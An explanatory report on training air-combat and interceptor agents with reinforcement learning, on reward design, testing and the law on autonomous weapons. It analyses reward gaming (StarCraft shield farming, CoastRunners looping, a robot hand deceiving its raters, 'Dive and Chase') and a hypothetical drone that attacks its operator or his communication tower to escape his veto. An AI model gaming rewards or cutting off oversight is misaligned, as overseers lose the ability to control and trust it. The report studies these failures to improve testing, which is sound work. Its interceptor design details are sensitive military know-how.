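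A series of Navy flights suggests that Hivemind separates autonomous behaviours from control laws, which turn a command such as a new heading into movements of the control surfaces. The Navy and Shield AI validated the control laws and some basic autonomous behaviours in separate flights before the software flew a mission on BQM-177A target drones, according to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command. The FQ-44A may have a similar division, but this is an inference from a different aircraft.

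There is no public information on how much of the October manoeuvring was learned. Shield AI describes Hivemind as mission autonomy software, which can include hand-written rules as well as policies trained by reinforcement learning. If people wrote the rules for flying in formation, that part may have no reward. The reports describe the manoeuvres but not who would release a weapon.

Hivemind had first flown on the prototype of this jet in February 2026, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). In June the Air Force gave the company a production contract. Shield AI (2026) says a shared software standard lets the Air Force upgrade the mission software separately from the aircraft. This makes a new agent easy to install, but someone still has to test whether it flies safely.

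### How simulator errors break what an agent has learned

Dantas and colleagues write that more of what an agent learns in simulation carries over to a real aircraft if the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. A simulated aircraft can, for example, respond faster or slower than the real one.

If the simulated control surfaces respond at once but the real ones take 0.2 seconds, an agent that decides 50 times a second issues ten commands before it sees the full effect of the first. It may then keep correcting an error it has already corrected, turn too far, correct in the other direction and start to swing back and forth. Even much smaller differences can matter over a long fight, as Lockheed Martin's team found when it changed graphics processors.

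A conventional autopilot makes a tactical agent less sensitive to errors in the simulated flight dynamics. Because the autopilot moves the control surfaces, the agent needs only a rough estimate of how long a turn takes. Errors in the simulated missile or sensor can still make the agent fire too early or rely on a wrong distance.

### A real interceptor with a published reward

None of the accounts of the military flights above includes a reward formula, but Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko at TU Delft in the Netherlands published theirs in October 2026, in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. They trained a policy to fly a small propeller aircraft into an enemy drone. A working version would carry an explosive. The test aircraft weighs 2.9 kg, has a wingspan of 1.7 metres and has a single camera in the nose for viewing its target.

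Detection software draws a box around the target in each image. A Kalman filter estimates the target's position and speed by combining these noisy measurements with a prediction of how the target moves. The policy receives this estimate and sets the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder directly, so it handles both the tactics and the work of an autopilot. The interceptor's task is simpler than a fighter's because the target cannot shoot back and there is no separate decision to fire.

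The table shows the reward terms and their weights. At every step, the program calculates all the terms except the interception bonus and multiplies their total by a common scaling factor, which is not included in the numbers below.

| Term | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | +1.0 | Rises with closing speed and levels off above about 10 metres per second; negative when the distance grows |
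| Interception | +0.5 | Paid once, multiplied by the number of steps left in the episode |
| Centring | +0.4 | Highest when the target is in the middle of the image |
| Lost target | −1.5 | Grows to its full size after four seconds without a detection |
| Rotation | −0.7 | Penalises fast rolling, pitching and yawing |
| Abrupt control | −1.5 | Penalises large changes in the commands |
| Angle of attack | −2.0 | Applies above 10°, to keep the aircraft from stalling |

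Only the interception bonus depends on the outcome. The researchers tied it to the remaining time so that the agent would not linger near the target to collect the other rewards. The simplest kind of lingering, keeping the target perfectly centred without getting closer, would earn 0.4 per step, less than the 0.5 an interception earns for every step left.

The progress term is easier to exploit. It is the hyperbolic tangent of the closing speed divided by 10 metres per second, so a slow approach earns more points than a fast retreat over the same distance loses. At 50 steps per second, closing 100 metres at 10 metres per second earns about 381 points, while retreating the same distance at 40 metres per second loses only about 125. A potential-based bonus would cancel out over such a loop, apart from discounting. The agent did not learn to fly these loops, perhaps because it would lose sight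 of the target while retreating and forgo the interception bonus.

The reward weights affected how the aircraft flew. Every policy the researchers trained began at full throttle. The policy they later flew also slowed down when it had lost its target for some time. This behavior appeared only after they reduced the reward for quick interceptions and increased the reward for keeping the target in view. They acknowledge that such large rewards for watching the target make the policy more robust to poor images but worse at intercepting.

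### Training for an aircraft that nobody can model exactly

Van Hamersveld and colleagues used PPO with a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward ten seconds ahead keeps about 61% of its value. Their curriculum has ten stages. The first has a close, slow target, and later ones add distance, acceleration, wind and longer gaps in detection. The agent moves to the next stage when it intercepts the target in 75% of episodes. It got stuck in the ninth stage, and training stopped there for lack of computing power.

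At the start of the first stage, about 30% of episodes ended in an interception, because an aircraft that stayed level usually hit the target. With an outcome-only reward, the agent would therefore have had many early successes to learn from, as in Zhang's air combat curriculum. The Delft team doesn't report testing such a reward, so its results don't show whether the other six terms were necessary.

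To prepare the policy for the real aircraft, the team randomly changed properties of the simulated aircraft in each episode, by up to 25% in the last stage the agent reached. A policy that works across all these versions cannot depend on the exact behaviour of any one of them, but it flies more cautiously than a policy trained on an exact model could. The team also varied the control rate and simulated wrong boxes, delayed images and periods when the camera missed the target.

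In simulation, the policy beat two conventional guidance methods under most conditions. One exception was a target flying steadily at 20 metres per second, faster than the targets in training. Pure pursuit, which keeps the nose pointed at the target, caught it in 91.8% of episodes, compared with 70.2% for the learned policy. The policy intercepted 83.3% of targets when it chased them from behind, the usual case in training, but only 47.2% when it approached at 45°.

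### What happened in the air

The team trained more than 120 policies and reported flight results for the one that succeeded. They tested this policy first against virtual targets inserted into the camera data by a program, and then against a second aircraft whose pilot tried to evade.

| Target | Attempts | Interceptions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | Turned away about 70 metres from the target |
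| Virtual, moving at 8 metres per second | 8 | 4 | Two near misses; two attempts aborted after the interceptor steered away |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 | In one attempt, the camera had locked on to a bird or another aircraft |

The three real interceptions are less certain than the virtual ones. Pilots on the ground switched the policy off at the last moment to avoid a collision, and the target's flight recorder failed 17 seconds after launch. The researchers used video images to estimate distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, all more than the 3 metres that counted as an interception in training. In the last two cases the interceptor then passed under the target, so it probably came closer than the images show.

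The results are also far from the intended use, which is stopping drones such as the Shahed that fly at over 250 km/h (about 70 m/s). The interceptor reaches about 40 m/s, and its target in the real flights flew at roughly 15 m/s. The team didn't test the conventional guidance methods in real flight, so the evidence that the learned policy is better comes only from simulation.

Several failures came from mismatches between training and flight. In early tests, the aircraft sent the policy flight data only 10 to 20 times a second, but the policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. With ten updates a second, an interceptor flying at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres between updates, which is the full error it is allowed. Matching the rates was one of the keys to success.

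Another mismatch came from one of the policy's inputs, the time since the start of the engagement. In training, this time never exceeded the length of an episode. On the real aircraft, the program kept running while a person switched the policy's control on and off, so the time rose far beyond any value in training and the policy behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input. A similar problem probably explains the two aborted attempts against the moving virtual target, in which the filter seems to have produced impossible distances.

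After the flights, the team discovered the largest known error, a bug in the training simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The policy still intercepted real targets, and it did only slightly worse in the corrected simulator than before. The direction of the error may have helped, because an agent that learned to fly a sluggish aircraft has control to spare in a more agile one. If the bug had made turning twice as easy, the policy would probably have relied on turns that the real aircraft could not make.

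The researchers kept the faulty policy because they had stopped training new ones after the first successful flights, so that all later flights would test the same policy and could be compared. The X-62A teams changed thousands of lines of code per flight, which let them improve their software but made the flights harder to compare.

The Delft policy also constantly swung the rudder from side to side, which nobody had intended. It did this in simulation and in flight, and the aircraft visibly yawed back and forth. The swings shrank as the target came closer. When the researchers fed the policy a false distance, the size of the swings depended on the false distance rather than the real one.

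The researchers first suspected that the swinging let the policy view the target from different angles to judge its distance, but it continued when they gave the policy a perfect camera. The swinging also didn't seem to help the policy find a lost target or slow the aircraft down. When a conventional controller took over the rudder, the policy intercepted about as many targets as before. This led the researchers to suspect that the swinging earned reward in some way, but they did not confirm it.

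## Explaining and testing tactics that nobody specified

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had killed its own operator. The drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on every strike. Hamilton said the drone attacked the operator because each refusal kept it from earning points. He said the trainers then made it lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop its attacks.

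No such simulation took place. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…*, Hamilton later said the story was a hypothetical from outside the military, and the Air Force denied running any such test. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had published the story, corrected it on 2 June 2023, PolitiFact reported.

The story is therefore not evidence about real agents, but its reasoning is sound. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 1 point each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 7, and one that silences the operator scores 10. A penalty of 5 for killing the operator lowers the score for doing so to 5, but destroying the tower still scores 10. Each penalty deters only the behavior that the designer anticipated. Researchers call it reward gaming when an agent collects a high reward in a way that defeats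 the reward's purpose.

An outcome-only reward would not have helped. If the drone got +1 for destroying all ten sites and 0 otherwise, an obedient drone would always get 0.

The rules of the simulation matter more here than the kind of reward. The drone gains from cutting the link only if it is allowed to fire without an order. If its weapons stay locked until the operator approves a strike, a drone cut off from its operator scores 0. The War Zone similarly asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks.

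### Points without victory

Reward gaming is common in games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, many of them directly from the researchers involved. The case closest to air combat comes from small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that grow back, and the agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for their shields to recover and shoot the shields down again.

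Suppose an agent earns one point for each point of damage it deals to a unit with 100 points of health and 50 of regenerating shields. Destroying the unit earns 150 points once, but stripping its shields four times earns 200 and leaves it alive to be farmed for more. A damage reward can therefore work in one simulator and fail in another. The AlphaDogfight simulator did not allow this exploit because lost health never came back.

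Dharna and colleagues draw this lesson from an older case, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent rewarded with the game's points found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

Designers accept this risk because agents may reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. Winning the dungeon game NetHack is so difficult that a reward for winning alone gives agents no usable signal, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters there instead of going deeper.

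Human judgement can also fail as a reward. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose those in which it seemed closest to grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The same problem could arise if an agent trained on pilots' ratings of recorded dogfights.

### What a win does not count

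An agent rewarded only for winning can't earn reward by circling or waiting, but someone still has to define a win. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a dogfighting agent that gets its final reward only if a missile brings down the opponent. The designers specifically excluded ramming, which would also have destroyed the target.

A win-or-lose reward is unaffected by anything outside its definition of a win or a loss. Suppose one tactic wins 90% of fights and loses the rest, but often sends a missile towards a passing airliner. Another wins 89%, loses the rest and endangers nobody. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first tactic averages 0.80 and the second 0.78, so training should favour the first, however great the danger to the airliner. An agent that wins with empty fuel tanks also gets the full +1 if the episode ends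 before it has to fly home.

Escalation is even harder to include, because simulations usually start after someone has decided to fight. In Zhang's simulator, the only other aircraft is an enemy, so the agent never meets one that it should leave alone, and shooting first cannot start a war.

A handcrafted reward has the same gaps unless its designer fills them. The main terms of PHANG-MAN's reward, for example, do not cover fuel or bystanders. Adding terms is a familiar way to fill such gaps, but a designer can also keep the outcome-only reward and change what counts as a loss. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, descending below 1,000 feet counted as a defeat.

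Designers also need to keep agents away from faults in the simulator. In *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the pursuing aircraft loses 2,000 points and the episode ends if it drops below 2,000 feet. The designers added this penalty because contact with the ground caused errors in the flight model. Designers can do this only for faults that someone has noticed. After the StarCraft researchers removed the reward for regrown shields, their agents found a way to break the simulator, according to Dharna and colleagues.

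### Dive and Chase

An agent can also win by exploiting its opponent. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (Han, Cheng and Lv, 2024) reports an example with simulated F-16s. The agent chose one of eight standard manoeuvres every second. Its reward was 20 points for a win and −20 for a loss, plus smaller terms for damage and angles. It trained against an opponent with hand-written rules for tracking, escaping, adjusting its speed and protecting itself. Under the protection rule, the opponent stopped fighting and climbed whenever it fell below 1,000 metres.

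The simulator counted an aircraft as crashed only below 10 metres, so the agent could fight in nearly a kilometre of air that its opponent avoided. The agent learned to lead the fight downwards until the opponent broke off to climb, and then to get behind it. The researchers named this tactic "Dive and Chase".

To find out how much the agent relied on each rule, Han and colleagues switched the opponent's rules on and off and ran 400 fights for each combination. The table shows five of the eight results.

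| Opponent's rules besides tracking | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.00% | 30.50% |
| Escape and speed adjustment | 55.75% | 31.25% |
| Protection | 70.75% | 15.25% |
| Protection and escape | 85.50% | 9.50% |
| All three (the training opponent) | 85.75% | 9.25% |

The rule meant to keep the opponent safe made it much easier to beat. When the opponent did not follow this rule, the agent still won more often than it lost, but its win rate fell by about 30 percentage points. Testing the agent only against its training opponent would have greatly overstated its skill.

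Dive and Chase wins fights, so a reward for winning alone would also favour it, and the handcrafted terms are probably not the cause. Its usefulness depends on whether real opponents also refuse to fight below a certain altitude, and the reward contains no information about that.

### Splitting a decision into its reward terms

When a reward has several terms, people can check which of them led to a decision. At Cranfield University in Britain, Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues applied a method called reward decomposition to a simulated dogfight (*Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, 2023). They extended it in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024), where the agent's reward had terms for track angle, adverse angle and distance, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

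An ordinary agent of this type learns one value Q(s, a) for each action. The Cranfield agent has a separate network for each term and adds the results:

Q(s, a) = Q for track angle + Q for adverse angle + Q for distance.

It then takes the action with the highest sum. This works because the reward is a sum, so the expected return splits into the same three parts. Here is an invented example with two possible actions.

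| Action | Track angle | Adverse angle | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up and turn left | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Slow down and turn right | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 6.4 |
| Difference | −0.1 | +1.1 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

The agent slows down and turns right because it predicts that a better position behind the opponent will gain it 1.1 points, more than the 0.6 points it loses by staying farther away.

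Saldiran and colleagues found a fault this way. They started two fights from mirror-image positions against a target flying straight. In one, the agent turned left towards the target and closed in. In the other, it turned right but then hung back. The decomposed values showed that the distance network's values favoured speeding up, but the adverse-angle network's value for slowing down was high enough to give that action the highest total. Because a good policy should treat left and right alike, the researchers concluded that this one was flawed.

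During a fight, the values changed too quickly for a person to follow, so the researchers divided the possible positions into regions, such as offensive, defensive and head-on. They then calculated each term's average share of the total value in each region. In one defensive region, the track angle had the largest share, although one might expect a human pilot to care more about getting behind the opponent.

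These shares can mislead. In the invented example, the track angle provides 48% of the chosen action's value, more than either of the other terms. But its value is nearly the same for both actions, so it has almost no effect on the choice. Comparing each term's value across actions better explains the agent's choice. This matters for the Cranfield agent because its values for rejected actions were often close to its value for the chosen one.

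Even a correct decomposition explains a decision only in terms of the reward. It can show that the agent slowed down to improve its adverse angle, but not whether a better adverse angle would help it win.

### Looking inside an agent that only learned to win

With an outcome-only reward, the table above would have a single column. It might list 0.20 for attacking and 0.15 for turning away, which would show that attacking has the higher expected reward but not why.

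A designer can learn a little more by predicting wins and losses separately. If we ignore discounting, an action's value is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The 0.20 might come from a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, and the 0.15 from 20% and 5%. A commander could then see that the agent accepts six times the risk of being shot down for a slightly higher score.

The network can also learn to predict things that have no effect on the reward. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learns to predict which player will own each point on the board as well as who will win. It uses the ownership predictions only to speed up training. An air combat agent could make similar predictions for people to inspect, such as how much fuel it will have left or how close it will come to another aircraft. These would show the expected consequences of a tactic without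 rewarding any of them, but they could be wrong in situations that were rare in training.

Saldiran and colleagues describe two other explanation methods that don't need several reward terms. One finds the moments when the best and worst actions differ most in value and shows people clips of them. Viewers don't have to watch whole fights, but the method can find only situations that came up in the simulation. The other replaces the neural network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree. A small tree usually performs worse than the network, and a tree large enough to match it is too complicated to read.

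The set of actions an agent chooses from can also make it easier to follow. A log from Han and colleagues' agent is a list of named manoeuvres, whereas PHANG-MAN's low-level policies produced 50 sets of control movements a second. People can also read hand-written rules directly, such as those Dantas and colleagues kept for threats and collisions. Both approaches can be used with either win-or-lose or handcrafted rewards.

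Researchers often learn more from experiments than from the agent's own numbers. Han and colleagues, for example, changed their agent's opponent, and the Delft team gave its interceptor a false distance. The handcrafted terms in the Delft reward did not make the swinging rudder predictable, and listing them afterwards did not explain it.

In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) consider the lack of explanations an obstacle to using reinforcement learning agents in sensitive military settings. They adapted several existing explanation methods to simulated multi-agent air combat, where people also need to understand how the aircraft work together.

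### Why beating yourself is not enough

Winning most self-play fights shows only that an agent can beat opponents like itself. It may still lose to an opponent that plays differently. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. The researchers froze KataGo and trained new agents, called adversaries, solely to beat it.

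Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead before moving. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack. The new adversary exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

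Yet both adversaries lost to human amateurs. The second adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and an amateur beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single rating cannot describe this cycle. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but real training stops long before that. Real training mostly removes the weaknesses that the agent's own copies happen to exploit.

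Capturing the ring does win the game, so the reward was not the problem. A more detailed reward would have helped only if its designer had already known about the weakness. Training KataGo against the attack did not fully remove the weakness.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo as often as they liked, whereas an enemy would need a copy of an air combat agent to do the same. But the attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves. An enemy without a copy might therefore be able to develop an attack by practising against its own agents. Even Falco, which was trained in a large league, eventually lost a fight to a person who had adapted to it.

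Self-play can also fail without an outside attacker. When one of Greco's two agents began to dominate the other, the weaker one no longer tested it much. Greco names robustness as one of the main bottlenecks and suggests training against a larger league.

### What testing would have to cover

Testers can use the terms of a handcrafted reward to decide what to check first. If the agent earns points for position, for example, testers can check whether it delays a win to collect more of them. An outcome-only reward has no such terms, so testers have to start from the rules of the mission and measure everything that could matter, including fuel, distance to friendly aircraft and where missed shots end up. They should measure these for an agent with a handcrafted reward too, since its designer may have left them out of the reward. Some scenarios also need neutral aircraft, or an order to withdraw,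 so that fighting is the wrong choice.

The opponents should include human pilots, scripted aircraft with unusual habits and adversaries trained against a frozen copy of the agent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) explains that trained adversaries give a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much worse an agent does against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium player would. An agent that loses 90% of its fights to an adversary is at least that vulnerable, but if the adversary fails, a longer search might still find one that wins.

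Large numbers of ordinary fights cannot replace this search. If an agent endangers a friendly aircraft in 0.3% of fights, 1,000 independent tests still have about a 5% chance of missing it. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. A fast simulator can run that many, but the result applies only to the mix of opponents tested, and an enemy who knows how to cause the failure could cause it in nearly every fight.

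Testers also need to vary the simulator, because an agent that depends on one missile model or perfect sensor data may fail when either changes. Starting fights from mirror-image positions can reveal faults like the one at Cranfield. Dantas and colleagues say the next step towards deployment is testing with the real software and hardware connected to the simulation.

Some errors appear only in flight. Sandia National Laboratories' *Teaching drones to play tag* describes tests in which two drones tried to reach a base guarded by two others. The attackers had learned in simulation to make the defenders crash into each other. On real drones, the team had to handle draining batteries, small communication delays and the wind from other drones' rotors, which are hard to simulate fully. The drones are about 3.5 inches wide, so crashes are cheap and the team can quickly test an improved version.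 However, the defenders followed a fixed rule for intercepting their targets. Defenders that also avoided each other would be a harder test of the tactic.

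## Human control and the law of autonomous weapons

Most air combat research automates manoeuvring, while the law of autonomous weapons mainly concerns choosing and attacking targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Under this definition, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that people have already chosen.

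An agent could therefore fly every turn of a dogfight without being an autonomous weapon, as long as a person picks the target and fires. Many of the agents in earlier sections are harder to classify because their simulators or test setups left out one of these decisions.

| Agent | Who chooses the target | Who decides when to fire |
|---|---|---|
| PHANG-MAN and Falco | Nobody: there is only one opponent | Nobody: damage is automatic |
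| Zhang's agent | Nobody: there is only one opponent | The agent |
| Centaur on the Gripen E | One known opponent in the tests | The pilot, on a cue from the agent |
| Delft interceptor | Detection software | Nobody: the aircraft is the weapon |

In a real fighter, a pilot could assign Zhang's agent a target and let it choose when to launch. With the Delft interceptor, flying and firing cannot be separated. In testing, interception failed when its camera locked on to a bird or another aircraft. In combat, the same error could kill someone even if the policy flew well.

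A person's control over firing also depends on the range. If a pilot needs five seconds to confirm a shot while two aircraft close at 600 metres per second, the aircraft come 3 km closer in that time. This is 7.5% of a starting distance of 40 km, but about four times the depth of the gun zone in the AlphaDogfight simulator. A pilot can realistically approve individual shots at long range, but in a gunfight would have to approve the target in advance and let the aircraft time the shots.

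An agent trained with weapons that fire without a pilot's approval learns manoeuvres that are useful only if the weapon fires. If the pilot then withholds approval during a head-on pass, the aircraft has taken the risk without getting a shot. Designers could prevent this by including delayed and refused approvals in the training fights, whichever kind of reward they use.

### The American directive

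In the United States, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

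The 2023 text requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, and some supervised defences, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. An uncrewed wingman would therefore need this review if it searched an area and picked its own targets, but could be exempt if it only chose when to fire at an aircraft its operator had selected.

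Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests, including tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A high win rate against past copies of the same agent would not be enough. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions.

The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for auditable design methods and data sources. An audit would naturally cover the reward function, but the directive does not require any particular kind of reward.

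### What a weapons review has to establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states that are studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

According to the ICRC, a reviewer must be able to anticipate how the weapon will operate in normal use. The law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this prohibition covers a system so opaque that its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and compares using such a system to firing blind. It is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after launch.

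That last concern does not apply to the agents in earlier sections, because their developers stop training before the agents fly, so testers can examine the exact version that will go into use. Opacity is still a problem. The Delft team could test its frozen policy as often as it liked but did not find out why the rudder swung.

A state must review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function or effects. An agent that selects targets or fires would probably need a new review each time its developers retrain it. It is less clear whether an agent that only manoeuvres would need one, because it influences which shots the pilot gets but does not choose what to attack.

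Air combat is among the easier cases for these rules. Militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. An enemy fighter is a military target by its nature and will still be one when the missile arrives, whereas a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the afternoon. The harder problems are telling a fighter from an airliner and sparing a pilot who has bailed out, whom the law protects.

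Users of an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC concludes that they must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before activating the weapon, for the whole area and period in which it will operate. That is feasible only if they tightly limit the targets, area and time.

### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

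A UN group of government experts adopted its final report in early September 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the last session, the chair said that the report describes autonomous weapons by what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on what the weapon is meant to do. An agent that can find and attack targets alone, but whose operators plan to assign it each target, might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the American definition and as autonomous under the UN description.

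The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). States interpret this differently. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not understand the text to require constant direct control, or to rule out autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a person has authorised. Under that interpretation, a learned policy could do all the manoeuvring.

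Earlier drafts came closer to regulating how developers train a system. The experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) called for testing in realistic simulations and for measures against unintended bias, including bias in data sets. A draft from July 2026 required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped those four requirements and all references to design and development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

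In November, the treaty's Seventh Review Conference had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed the decision on whether that instrument will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

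Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the text was weakened during the final night. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Russia had reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference. Løvold, who favours a treaty, argues that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, given the consensus rule, while the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

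### Behaviour, with little about training

None of these provisions requires or forbids a particular reward. The table lists the point at which each comes closest to the subject.

| Rule or text | Main concern | Closest point to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement, testing, approval | Design methods and data that people can audit |
| Article 36 review | Whether the weapon's use would be lawful | Any evidence of how the weapon will behave |
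| UN draft, December 2025 | Human control, testing, legal review | Bias in data sets |
| UN experts' report, September 2026 | Human control and compliance with the law | References to design and development removed |
| Review conference, November 2026 | Drafting work for 2027 and 2028 | None |

Regulators have good reason to address an agent's behaviour before its reward function. Greco trained two agents with the same reward, and one landed nearly nine times as many shots as the other. Approving a reward function would therefore guarantee little about the trained agent. The reward is still useful evidence for a reviewer, because it shows what the designers counted as a loss and what they left out.

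### The dispute over unpredictable weapons

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all others, it proposes limits on targets, area, duration and scale. It also wants states to act before autonomous weapons are widespread, as they did when they banned blinding lasers.

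How much of air combat this would affect depends on the wording. In the summary of its position paper, the ICRC proposes to ban weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The July UN draft referred only to effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. Nobody can predict every turn a learned dogfighting policy will make, so its functioning might fail the ICRC's stricter test. Its effects could still be predictable if it is allowed to attack only one designated aircraft, inside a closed area, for ten minutes.

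Opponents of new rules argue that existing law is enough when states test their weapons, limit their use and supervise them. In November, Russia said that the law of war already governs autonomous technology, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Directive 3000.09 partly supports this position, because it specifies who must approve a weapon and what the tests must cover. A government can also update such a policy more quickly than a group of more than a hundred states can amend a treaty.

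But a government can weaken its own policy just as fast, and the ICRC points out that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. Testing also has limits, and in war an enemy can hack or deceive the weapon.

A third position is that refusing such weapons gives an advantage to rival countries that build them. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a global ban in 2021, partly because it expected Russia and China not to keep their commitments. Compliance would be difficult to verify because an inspector looking at an aircraft cannot tell whether its software waits for a pilot's approval, and an update could quickly remove that step.

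The argument is strongest when seconds matter, as with guns or incoming missiles, and weaker at long range, where a pilot has time to approve a shot. It also supports fast weapons more than unpredictable ones. A commander gains little from an aircraft that might attack the wrong target, so a ban limited to weapons with unpredictable effects would disadvantage a careful air force less than a ban on autonomy. The ICRC concedes that anti-personnel mines are still in use because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do, but it notes that the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since a treaty banned the mines.

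### Does an outcome-only reward remove human judgement?

Handcrafted rewards contain decisions that people can read and dispute. For example, a pilot can look at PHANG-MAN's penalty for following too closely and say that it is too small. A reward of only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss includes no such penalty to discuss, and the agent may learn to follow at a distance that nobody considered.

With a win-or-lose reward, developers still use much of their judgement when they define a win, set the value of a draw and choose the training fights. A reviewer has to look for that judgement in the simulator's code and the training plan instead of in one formula.

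The judgement in a handcrafted reward also differs from the judgement the law requires. PHANG-MAN's reward terms concern angles, distance, gunfire and height, none of which helps to determine whether an aircraft is a lawful target. According to the ICRC, people have to make that decision for the particular attack and remain accountable for it, so designers cannot make it in advance through a reward.

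Adding a penalty for civilian harm to the reward would not solve this. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for a kill, subtracts 10 for hitting an airliner and gives 0 for holding fire. If the missile is certain to destroy the enemy but has a probability p of also hitting an airliner, the expected reward for firing is 1 − 10p. An agent that maximizes this reward will fire whenever the risk is below 10%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but the agent still trades civilian lives for kills at a fixed rate. The law requires the attacker to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of the particular attack, and to take feasible precautions, such as waiting until the airliner has passed. In this case, a limit on where and when the aircraft may fire would protect the airliner better than either a win-or-lose or a handcrafted reward.

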